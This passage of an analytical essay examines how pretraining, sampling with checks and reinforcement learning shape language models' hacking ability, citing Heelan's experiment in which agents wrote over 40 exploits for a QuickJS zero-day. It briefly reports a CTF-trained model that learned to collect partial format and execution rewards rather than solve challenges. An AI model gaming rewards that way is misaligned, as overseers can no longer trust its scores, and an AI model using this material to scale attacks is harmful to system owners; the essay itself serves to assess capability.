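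P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the other 910 have an error rate of 0.001% each, the whole answer is correct about 40% of the time.

But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct only about 0.01% of the time. The optimistic conclusion depends on the further hypothesis that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis rather than a derivation, and nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one test. The hypothesis is plausible for an essay that develops a single idea, but less plausible for an intrusion through several machines, each of which requires new decisions.

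There is also evidence that errors do accumulate. Teacher forcing doesn't train a model to continue from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compares a model's total error over a passage with its average error per step. If mistakes didn't cause further mistakes, the total would grow in proportion to length. The paper concludes that errors do accumulate and that perplexity doesn't reveal it. Perplexity scores each prediction after the true text, not the model's own, so it can't easily detect accumulation.

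*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the identical error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models must already have had most of the necessary ability. The value of r in the formula above therefore depends on whether something prompts the model to recheck its work, as an error message from the target often will in hacking.

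### Predicting more than the next token

If the visible answer gives too much away, one remedy is to make the model predict further ahead. In multi-token prediction, the model has extra outputs that predict the second next token, the third and so on, all from the same preceding text. With k tokens to predict at each position, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_m log p_m(x_t₊m | x₁, …, x_t)

where m runs from 1 to k. When k is 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. The extra outputs serve only for training in the experiments by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, and the finished model still writes one token at a time. On star graphs with two paths of five points, predicting just two tokens gave 100% accuracy after 500,000 examples. Next-token prediction stayed at 50% whatever the amount of data.

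Removing the shortcut explains only part of the advantage of multi-token models. Huang and colleagues also tried graphs that branch at every point, so the path so far never determines the next step. Next-token models learned these graphs and improved with size and data, but multi-token models still did better in most settings.

To find out why, the researchers analysed a two-layer network on the smallest possible puzzle. In one example, the arrows are 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, the start is 3 and the goal is 0, so the first step should be 6. Under multi-token prediction, the network must also predict the next token, 0. This extra prediction is made from the first layer's output, so it directly trains that layer to find the goal in the list of arrows. The second layer then only has to find the point whose arrow leads to the goal.

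Under next-token prediction, the first layer has to learn to find the goal at the same time as the second learns to trace the arrow back, because neither step is useful without the other. Huang and colleagues prove that multi-token training leads to the backward method in this simplified network. They also observed the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths.

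*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes another remedy, NextLat. At each position, a transformer computes an internal state, a list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. NextLat trains the transformer together with a small second network, which must predict the next internal state from the current one and the next token. Because the second network doesn't receive the earlier text, this training encourages each state to contain all the information from that text needed to predict what follows. NextLat solved close to 100% of star graphs in all three sizes tested, up to seven paths of seven points.

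Both groups also used other tasks, including Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which it must make a set of conditions true together:

| Test | Next-token prediction | Changed training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, Huang and colleagues | 60.3% | 64.9% when predicting seven tokens |
| 3-SAT, Huang and colleagues | 10.4% | 87.5% when predicting seven tokens |
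| Countdown, Teoh and colleagues | 33.1% | 57.3% with multi-token prediction, 58.7% with NextLat |
| Average of eight language tests, Teoh and colleagues | 58.8% | 58.7% with multi-token prediction, 59.2% with NextLat |

The two sets of Countdown results come from different set-ups, so their baselines aren't comparable. The last row matters most for language models, because its models had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens of web text. The large gains seen on the puzzles almost disappear there. Either ordinary text rarely blocks learning the way star graphs do, or these multiple-choice tests require little planning. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models might benefit more.

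In another experiment, closer to working in an unfamiliar system, they trained models on routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. On ordinary routes, every model chose a legal next turn 100% of the time. But when the researchers forced random detours on new journeys, the next-token model completed 85% of these journeys legally, compared with 95% for NextLat and for multi-token prediction. The next-token model had learned a flawed map of the streets, which began to matter when it left its expected route.

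These changes to training still don't reward success at the task. Multi-token prediction rewards a model for matching the text, and NextLat also rewards it for matching its own internal states on that text. If the text records a failed break-in, both reward the model for predicting the failure. They can help a model discover a method that the text reflects, but they don't train it to prefer the outcomes people want. Some leading models use such changes, including DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with multi-token prediction. Pretraining therefore no longer always means next-token prediction alone.

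### Correct answers that make unlikely text

Another failure depends on how probable the correct answer is. *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by McCoy and colleagues, tested language models on simple ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message should make no difference. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely text and 13% when it was unlikely text. Models also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with shifts that people rarely use.

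McCoy and colleagues had predicted such effects from the way the models were trained. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's decoding favours a rare word over a common one by 10 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in text. Together, these make the common word 10 times as likely as the rare one. Choosing the more likely word lowers the prediction loss across typical text, but it gives the wrong answer when a cipher's message really does contain the rare word. If the decoding were completely certain, word frequency would make no difference, so the effect depends on the decoding being unreliable.

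Writing out the steps helps, but a model's accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 decode messages step by step, and its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the answer's probability. McCoy and colleagues repeated their earlier tests on OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. It did much better overall, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones.

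By 2026, o1 was an old model, so these scores are weak evidence of what current systems can decode. The direction of the error is more likely to last, because every leading model still begins with pretraining. It could matter in hacking, which often involves exact strings unlike ordinary prose. The participant who lost an hour to ChatGPT's nearly correct string in 2023 may have run into a similar error, although the cause can't be determined from that case. An agent with tools can easily avoid the problem by running a program to do the decoding, since the program's accuracy doesn't depend on how likely the message is.

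### Why training is less short-sighted than its name

The phrase "next-token prediction" suggests that a model learns to look only one token ahead. In a transformer, however, each position can use the internal states of all the earlier ones. When the model predicts a token badly, training therefore also adjusts how it processed the text before that token. If h_i is an internal state at position i, below the final layer, and ℓ_t is the loss on token t, the signal that trains h_i is a sum over everything that comes later:

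∂L/∂h_i = (1/T) Σ_t>i ∂ℓ_t/∂h_i

A program might name a file in its first lines and open it hundreds of lines later. Training the model to predict the later line encourages it to store the name when it first appears, even if the name doesn't help predict the next token. Only the final output at each position is used solely to predict the next token.

This reply fails on the star graph. Later tokens can train the earlier positions only while the model still predicts those tokens poorly. The shortcut lets the model predict them almost perfectly, so their loss terms shrink to nearly zero before the model has learned to plan. In ordinary text, later passages usually remain hard to predict, so their loss continues to train the earlier positions.

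Eran Malach's 2023 paper *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* gives a more general reason for optimism. It proves that even a simple linear next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if the training text includes suitable intermediate steps before each answer. A standard example is parity, which is whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answer is yes. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so a model that ignores even one digit does no better than guessing.

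Now suppose the text gives the running result after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new digit. The model can learn this small rule from every position and apply it as often as needed. Malach measures the difficulty of a function partly by its "length complexity", the number of intermediate tokens a predictor needs to learn it.

Malach's theorem is consistent with the star-graph result because the order of the text differs. In the star graph, the intermediate points come after the hard decision, too late to help with it, whereas Malach's steps come before the answer. The theorem shows that next-token prediction sets no general limit on which computable skills a model can learn, but it assumes that somebody has supplied the right steps. A program can generate those steps for a well-understood calculation, but for an unknown vulnerability,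 finding them is the hard part, as it was in Cho's argument.

### From star graphs to hacking

Security writing sometimes has the same awkward order as the star graph. An advisory may name the flawed component in its first sentence and then explain the flaw. A model that reads the true text during training can predict the explanation fairly easily once the component has been named, while the researcher's main achievement was identifying that component. A write-up that starts with the observations and works towards the flaw is more like Malach's training text. The proportion of each kind of write-up in the training data could therefore affect what a model learns, even if the facts were the same.

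The resemblance is only partial, because star graphs contain no hints about the right path, while Xu and colleagues point out that real tasks such as writing code often do. A model can therefore gradually learn to find flaws, as the comparison with hash inversion showed, whereas partial skill brings no benefit on a star graph. Real text also mixes easy and hard problems, much like the training that let small transformers plan 15 steps ahead.

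The comparison is weaker still because hacking agents can write out their reasoning, try something and read the result. AISI's range has 32 steps, far more than the seven that GPT-5.4 could plan silently, but an agent doesn't have to plan them all before its first move. If it meets five possible routes and can safely test each one, it needs at most five attempts, even if its first choice is no better than a guess. Planning matters more when a wrong move has serious consequences, such as triggering an alarm or locking an account, or when a route shows no sign of success until many steps later.

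No one appears to have tested whether the star-graph failure occurs in hacking tasks. If it does, we would expect models to make poor first choices but complete the rest of the task when given the right one. A tester could check this by supplying the first decision and measuring how much the success rate rises. If accumulated errors caused the failure instead, early choices would be sensible and mistakes would increase as the attempt went on. The remedies would also differ, since retries and error checks help with individual mistakes, while a model that hasn't learned the right method needs better-ordered text, written-out steps or training on its own successes.

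## What sampling and checking can get from a predictor

The prediction loss has no term for success, but someone using a model can select for success afterwards, by having it make many attempts and keeping one that passes a check. Model D in the earlier example succeeded only 1% of the time, but if a program can test each attempt, 1% may be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula behind pass@k gives the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds:

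P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a lemma, which requires that the attempts be independent and that something reliably pick out a successful one. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so Model D would succeed about 95% of the time. The imitation argument described a predictor stuck at a 30% success rate, which ten checked attempts would raise to 97%.

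The same formula shows how quickly the method becomes impractical:

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance of success within 300 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.0001 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.03% | About 3 million |

At a dollar per attempt, a 95% chance of at least one success costs $300 in the first row of the table and $3 million in the last. A guess at the 20 random letters behind a hash is right about 5 times in 10²⁹, so no budget would be large enough. Sampling and checking therefore help only if training has already made success reasonably likely.

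### When attempts or checks are unreliable

If every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt and the target stays the same, the attempts are independent even if the model has strong biases. A mistaken belief that affects all of them only lowers p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. But nobody knows p in advance, so 300 failures could mean bad luck or a hopeless task.

Independence does fail when one attempt changes the conditions for the next. On a live system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. If each failure has a probability d of ending the search, the chance of ever succeeding is

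p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, this is about 17%, however many attempts the attacker planned.

A weak check also sets a limit. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of wrong ones. The first answer to pass is then correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f is 1% and p is 0.01, that answer is correct about half the time. If p is 0.000001, it is correct about once in 10,000 times. More attempts don't improve either figure, so the rarer good answers are, the more accurate the check has to be.

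Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this problem in ordinary programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took programs that passed the standard tests in HumanEval, the problem set OpenAI had used to test Codex, and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often, so some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a program that passes the standard tests is more likely to be faulty.

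Repeating a weak check may not help much, because the checker can make the same mistake again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for the correlation between repeated checks when it divides a budget between attempts and checking.

Many hacking tests include a planted secret, which provides an unusually good check on whether an attack worked, but a vulnerability report comes with no such check. The security blog post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes how people in 2025 asked chatbots to find bugs in a file and write them up. Most of the reports were useless, and people sent them unchecked to companies that pay for bug reports.

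### Why next-token training tends to give coverage

Coverage is how much probability a model gives to good answers, and so how often sampling will find one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that next-token prediction improves coverage even though its formula doesn't mention it. They measure coverage by how badly the model underestimates the answers in its training distribution:

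Cov_N = P[ p_data(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a whole answer drawn from the data, and N is the number of attempts. Cov_N is the share of answers whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability in the data, so lower values are better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when someone samples about N answers and keeps the best.

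The prediction loss measures something closely related. Apart from the part that no model can avoid, the loss on whole answers is the average logarithm of the same ratio. An average can hide a group of answers that the model almost never produces. Take two invented models and a set of problems that each have one good answer, which the training text always gives:

| Model | Probability of the good answer | Average loss per answer | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 1,000 attempts |
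| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0.01 on every problem | 4.6 nats | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| F | 1 on 90% of problems, 10⁻¹⁸ on the rest | 4.1 nats | 90% | 90% |

F has the lower loss and is the better choice for a user who makes one attempt, but E is better for a user who can make 1,000. Cov₁₀₀₀, for which lower is better, is 0 for E and 10% for F, so it ranks them correctly for the larger budget.

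A low loss does guarantee some coverage. If D is the average excess loss on a whole answer, Chen and colleagues show that

Cov_N ≤ D / ln(N/e)

But if the excess loss is 5 nats, this guarantees a Cov_N of at most 10% only after about 10²² attempts. Excess loss generally grows with answer length, so the guarantee is weaker for longer answers.

The paper's main theorem gives a better bound, with no explicit dependence on length, for the model that fits the training text best. When a model underestimates the probability of a training answer by a factor of N, its loss on that answer rises by ln N. A model that did this to many answers would fit the text worse than the true probabilities do, so it couldn't be the best fit. A few rare answers can still make the loss enormous. If one answer in 10,000 never appears in the training sample and the model gives it zero probability, the expected loss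 is infinite, but coverage falls by only 0.01%.

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers that had to find paths through graphs. As training continued, the excess loss kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did, while for small N the two predicted it about equally well. In another experiment, the excess loss at the end of training rose in proportion to the length of the path, but coverage didn't change.

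The theorem offers limited reassurance about hacking. It assumes that the training text already contains good answers with reasonable probability, but the text doesn't contain exploits for unknown vulnerabilities. It also averages coverage over the whole text, so a model could miss every exploit in its training data and still have excellent average coverage. Finally, the theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the text exactly. Chen and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, plain gradient descent, the basic training method, can give much worse coverage of long answers than the best-fitting model has.

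A model can give more varied answers without gaining coverage, because spreading probability over bad answers doesn't help. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reports that a model pretrained to concentrate its probability was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than one that spread it widely.

### How much repeated attempts gain in practice

A year earlier, in *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help real models solve problems. They call pass@k "coverage".

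| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Real software issues (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% after 250 |
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | Maths problems | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 |
| Eight Pythia models | Competitive programming | 0% | 0% after 10,000 |

The best system of the time solved 43% of the software issues in a single attempt, fewer than a weaker model solved in 250 attempts. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues, compared with 24.0% for one attempt by GPT-4o, and cost less than a third as much.

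The Pythia models are pretrained-only, so their results show what they learned from prediction alone. The 57% probably overstates this, because the maths test checked only the final answer, and a model with 10,000 guesses can get the answer by luck when it is a small number. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions that had reached the right answer and found over 90% of them sound, but these came from a much stronger model on easier problems. Luck is far less likely to produce a working program, and the Pythia models never succeeded on the programming problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training, which would fit Chen and colleagues' assumption about the training text.

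Across a whole test, progress is slower than the repeated-attempt formula suggests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the chance of failure on individual maths problems falls exponentially with the number of attempts, then showed that the average over problems can fall only as a power of that number. The cause is a group of problems with tiny values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the values of p in a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model has failed to solve an average of 1/(k + 1) of the problems after k attempts, so 10% remain after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5, only 0.2% would remain after nine.

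Without a good way to check answers, most of the gain from extra samples disappears. On one set of maths problems, Brown and colleagues raised coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) from 82.9% to 98.4% by going from 100 attempts to 10,000. When they chose one answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, accuracy with the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern with newer models. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the chosen answer stayed at about 38%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that more samples can even make the choice worse. If a wrong answer is the most common one, a larger vote selects it more reliably.

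Some researchers have tried to get better attempts from a pretrained-only model without checking them. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples each text in proportion to the model's probability for the whole text, raised to a power. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and then continues in one of six equally likely ways, so each full text beginning with A has a probability of 10%. The other 40% of the time, it begins with B and always continues the same way. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power one token at a time, as at low temperature, makes the model choose A 84% of the time. Applying the same power to whole texts makes it choose the text beginning with B 98% of the time, because this method takes some account of where a first step leads.

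The paper reports that single attempts with this method did about as well on reasoning tests as a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) made the method 7 to 40 times faster and matched or improved its accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found little benefit on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the method raised a small pretrained-only model's score from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most likely token gave 13.3%. On older problems, the score stayed at 10.0%. The method helps only where good answers are already more probable than bad ones, because it doesn't test whether an answer works. Reinforcement learning does use such tests, but *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that this training can move pass@1 and pass@256 in opposite directions.

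### Forty exploits for one vulnerability

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which describes an experiment that applied search with an automatic check to hacking. He built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits for a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. The six scenarios had different protections and goals. The agents produced more than 40 distinct working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

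Heelan ran each agent ten times, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents solved most scenarios in under an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other runs Heelan had going in parallel. A program checked each exploit by testing whether it did something QuickJS normally doesn't allow. heise online's *AI and Security* contrasts the experiment with vaguer claims about AI hacking, because Heelan documented his method and published his prompts and tools.

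Heelan concludes that organisations' ability to develop exploits and break into networks may soon depend on how many tokens they can process over time, rather than how many hackers they employ. As the scenarios became harder, he kept finding solutions by spending more, until his budget became the limit. His results are good evidence for the kind of problem he tested, but one vulnerability in one program, QuickJS, can't establish a general relation between tokens and exploits. Heelan points out that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the protections, as human experts' exploits usually do, though the way GPT-5.2 combined its steps in the hardest scenario was new to Heelan.

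Both models had undergone extensive post-training, so the experiment shows what search can add to a finished system but not what pretraining alone would have achieved. With the same tools and budget, a model that had only been pretrained might have succeeded too rarely for ten runs to help. Heelan urged AI companies to publish tests on real, difficult targets, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) has since described Anthropic's evaluations of exploit development.

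### Learning from each failure

Within each run, Heelan's agents read source code, tried things and examined the results, rather than simply guessing and starting again. *Verifiable pXRD* (2026), a paper on working out crystal structures, distinguishes this kind of adaptive search from independent attempts.

In blind resampling, every attempt starts from the same prompt x, so the model draws from the same probabilities p(y | x) each time, and earlier failures don't affect later attempts. An agent that has tried y₁ and received the error message e₁ draws its next attempt from p(y | x, y₁, e₁), without any change to its parameters. Pretraining helps with this because the training text includes many people's responses to error messages.

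The saving can be enormous. Suppose a task requires m decisions, and the model gets decision i right with probability pᵢ. Blind resampling needs every decision to be right in the same attempt. If the target's response shows whether each decision worked, the agent can settle one before moving to the next:

Blind resampling: average attempts = 1 / (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m)

Step by step: average tries = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_m

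With six decisions and a 10% chance of getting each right, an attempt without feedback succeeds once in a million times, as in the last row of the first table. If the agent can check each decision before making the next, it needs 60 tries on average, and fewer if it avoids repeating its mistakes. This assumes that the target's response clearly shows whether a try was right and that a wrong try does no damage. A target that reports only failure gives the agent much less information.

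An agent can also choose among several possible actions before taking one. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a small model proposed actions for command-line tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol chose among them. The agent completed 64.6% of tasks with four proposals per step and 68.0% with eight. The small model must have proposed useful actions, but some of the success came from the much stronger model's judgement.

These differences make scores hard to compare. Ten blind attempts and ten rounds of revision might both be reported as a score for ten tries, but *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that such figures are "not the same observable". Brown and colleagues combined the two methods in their tests on software issues, where the model used tools within each attempt but started each one from scratch. Fresh starts remain useful because they remove the agent's own failures from the text it continues.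 Heelan ran each agent ten times, so it could both revise its work within a run and start fresh in the next.

Exploit writing suits this approach because an agent can search on its own copy of a program and use the result later. Heelan is less confident about moving through a live network or staying in it undetected, because part of the search has to happen on the target, where one wrong action can end it. He compares this to the work of engineers who keep companies' systems running. They can't experiment freely either, since a mistake might destroy a database. If companies began selling general-purpose models as fully automated replacements for those engineers, he would take it as a sign that the same models could probably automate much of the hacking done inside a network.

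## What training on success adds

Sampling and checking leave the model unchanged. After Heelan's agents had produced more than 40 working exploits, a new run would still have started from the same probabilities. Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses the result of each check to update the model's parameters, so that successful outputs become more likely. Premise 2 of the numbered argument therefore no longer applies. Whether the mismatch still limits finished models depends on how much this training can add to what the model learned by prediction.

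### From an attempt to an update

One round of this training on a hacking task might go as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the task, say 16, all from the same prompt.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward R, such as 1 for retrieving the hidden flag and 0 for failing.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. Researchers call the result the advantage.
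4. Training pushes up the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and pushes down the probability of those in attempts with a negative one.

For attempt i in a group of G, the advantage is

A_i = R_i − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same push, including pointless commands and mistakes that the model later repaired. Over many groups, commands that make no difference are about as common in failures as in successes, so the pushes on them roughly cancel out, while commands that lead to success become more likely.

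### The old loss on new text

Reinforcement learning is closely related to next-token prediction, though it looks very different. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes it as guessing and checking, followed by training with a next-token loss that weights each guess by its reward. A short derivation shows why this works.

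Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes attempt y when given task x. Its success rate on that task is

J(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

The direction that raises J(x) fastest is its gradient. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this is

∇J(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

This is known as the policy gradient, and a developer can estimate it by averaging over the model's own attempts. When R is either 0 or 1, the failures drop out of the average:

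∇J(x) = J(x) · E[∇log π(y | x) | y succeeds]

By the chain rule, log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the attempt, which is the total prediction loss with its sign reversed. For an agent, the sum covers only the tokens the model wrote, because the target's responses don't depend on the model's parameters.

Suppose a developer lets a model make many attempts at a task, discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the successes by ordinary next-token prediction. The first small update will, on average, point in exactly the direction that raises the success rate fastest. This requires the developer to pool all the successes and add up the loss over each attempt. The update changes the model's probabilities, so the model has to make new attempts for the next update to point in the direction of fastest improvement too.

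Subtracting the group average doesn't change the expected direction much, because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero. The subtraction mainly reduces noise and also lets the model learn from failures. Tsilivis and colleagues found that training on successes alone was sometimes unstable, which they attribute to the lack of negative rewards and the rarity of positive ones.

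In the imitation argument, a predictor stayed at a 30% success rate however much more text of the same kind it learned from. If it instead makes 100 attempts and then learns to predict only the 30 or so that worked, its success rate will rise. The formula for the loss is the same in both cases and has no term for success. The two cases differ in who wrote the text and how the developer selected it.

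The derivation doesn't cover a third kind of text, successful attempts by someone else. Learning to predict an expert's successes may well help, but they can depend on knowledge the model lacks, and they don't contain the model's own typical mistakes.

### Why there must be some success to start with

If all 16 attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the check. The same is true if all 16 succeed. A task with success rate p therefore gives a learning signal with probability

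1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

| Success rate per attempt | Share of problems that give a signal |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 15% |

With a success rate of 0.0001, the model makes about 10,000 attempts for each problem it learns from, compared with about 29 at a rate of 0.05. It would never recover the 20 random letters behind a hash. Reinforcement learning therefore needs the coverage that pretraining provides. A model that had learned nothing about computers from text would have almost no chance of finding a working exploit by chance.

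Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács ran into this problem in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with general post-training, to solve generated cryptography challenges by writing and running Python code. A correct flag earned a reward of 1.0. To guide the model, they also gave 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a properly formed request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. On the harder challenges, the model found the flag so rarely that it learned to earn the smaller rewards instead, so Muzsai and colleagues trained it only on easy ones.

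Even then, the model learned the easy rewards first. The share of answers in the right format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 training steps. The share of challenges it solved rose gradually, from 10% to 30%, over about 250 steps.

Developers can also raise the starting success rate by fine-tuning on examples before training on success. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* because the later training "can only reinforce trajectories that occasionally succeed". A trajectory is the full record of an attempt.

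### Creating an ability or drawing it out

If reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does, it may never add a new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after the training. For mathematics, it used pretrained-only models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning on checked answers. For programming and problems involving images, the starting models had already had some post-training.

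With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

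Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems the models had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. In programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, guessing a correct one is close to impossible. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably probable under the base models. They conclude that this training made good solutions easier to find but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did widen the range.

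ProRL, a 2025 paper by researchers at Nvidia, replied that longer training on more varied problems can also widen the range. It reported that the trained model solved some problems on which its starting model failed however many attempts it made. But repeated failure doesn't prove that a model has no chance. A model with a 0.3% success rate would still fail 1,000 times in a row about 5% of the time. The opposite claim, that the ability was already there, has a similar weakness because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Whether a model already had an ability therefore depends on how many attempts one counts.

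Tsilivis and colleagues show how one model can fit both descriptions. They trained small transformers on parity, the task that illustrated Malach's theorem. A quarter of the training examples included the running result digit by digit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After next-token prediction on about ten million examples with 50-digit strings, the models did no better than guessing when they always chose the most likely token. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction as many further examples.

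The models had already learned the method. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, the models wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got those answers right. They guessed the rest of the time, which gave an overall accuracy of 62.5%. Always choosing the most likely token hid the skill because short answers were more common in the text.

Rewarding correct answers changes this mixture. Nearly all the long answers pass the check, but only half the short guesses do. If the model learns to predict its own correct answers, and p is the share of long ones, the share after one round is

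p_next = 2p / (1 + p)

Each round of training on success doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from 25%, the share of long answers rises to 40% after one round and 57% after two. Once the share passes one third, the most likely output is a long answer, and accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. If only 1% of the text had shown the steps, six rounds would have been enough. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this combination of prediction and reinforcement learning succeeds efficiently unless the worked examples are exponentially rare.

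The theory assumes that the training text contains correct demonstrations and that prediction has taught the model to follow them. When the researchers trained models to multiply five-digit numbers, with worked steps in a quarter of the examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from almost zero to 100%. For seven-digit numbers, with steps in a tenth of the examples, the models hadn't learned the steps by prediction in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning failed too.

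Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school maths problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned entirely on worked solutions, and then higher. By the end, its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the later gains drew on pretraining, which would again mean that reinforcement learning brought out something the model had learned from text.

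*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, claiming that a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can carry a model beyond its base. This is plausible. A model with a 0.0001 chance of solving a hard problem learns almost nothing from attempting it directly. If practice on easier problems first raises that chance to 0.01, a batch of 16 attempts will include a success about 15% of the time, roughly 90 times as often as before. Each stage still reinforces only what the model can occasionally do, but that range changes as training proceeds.

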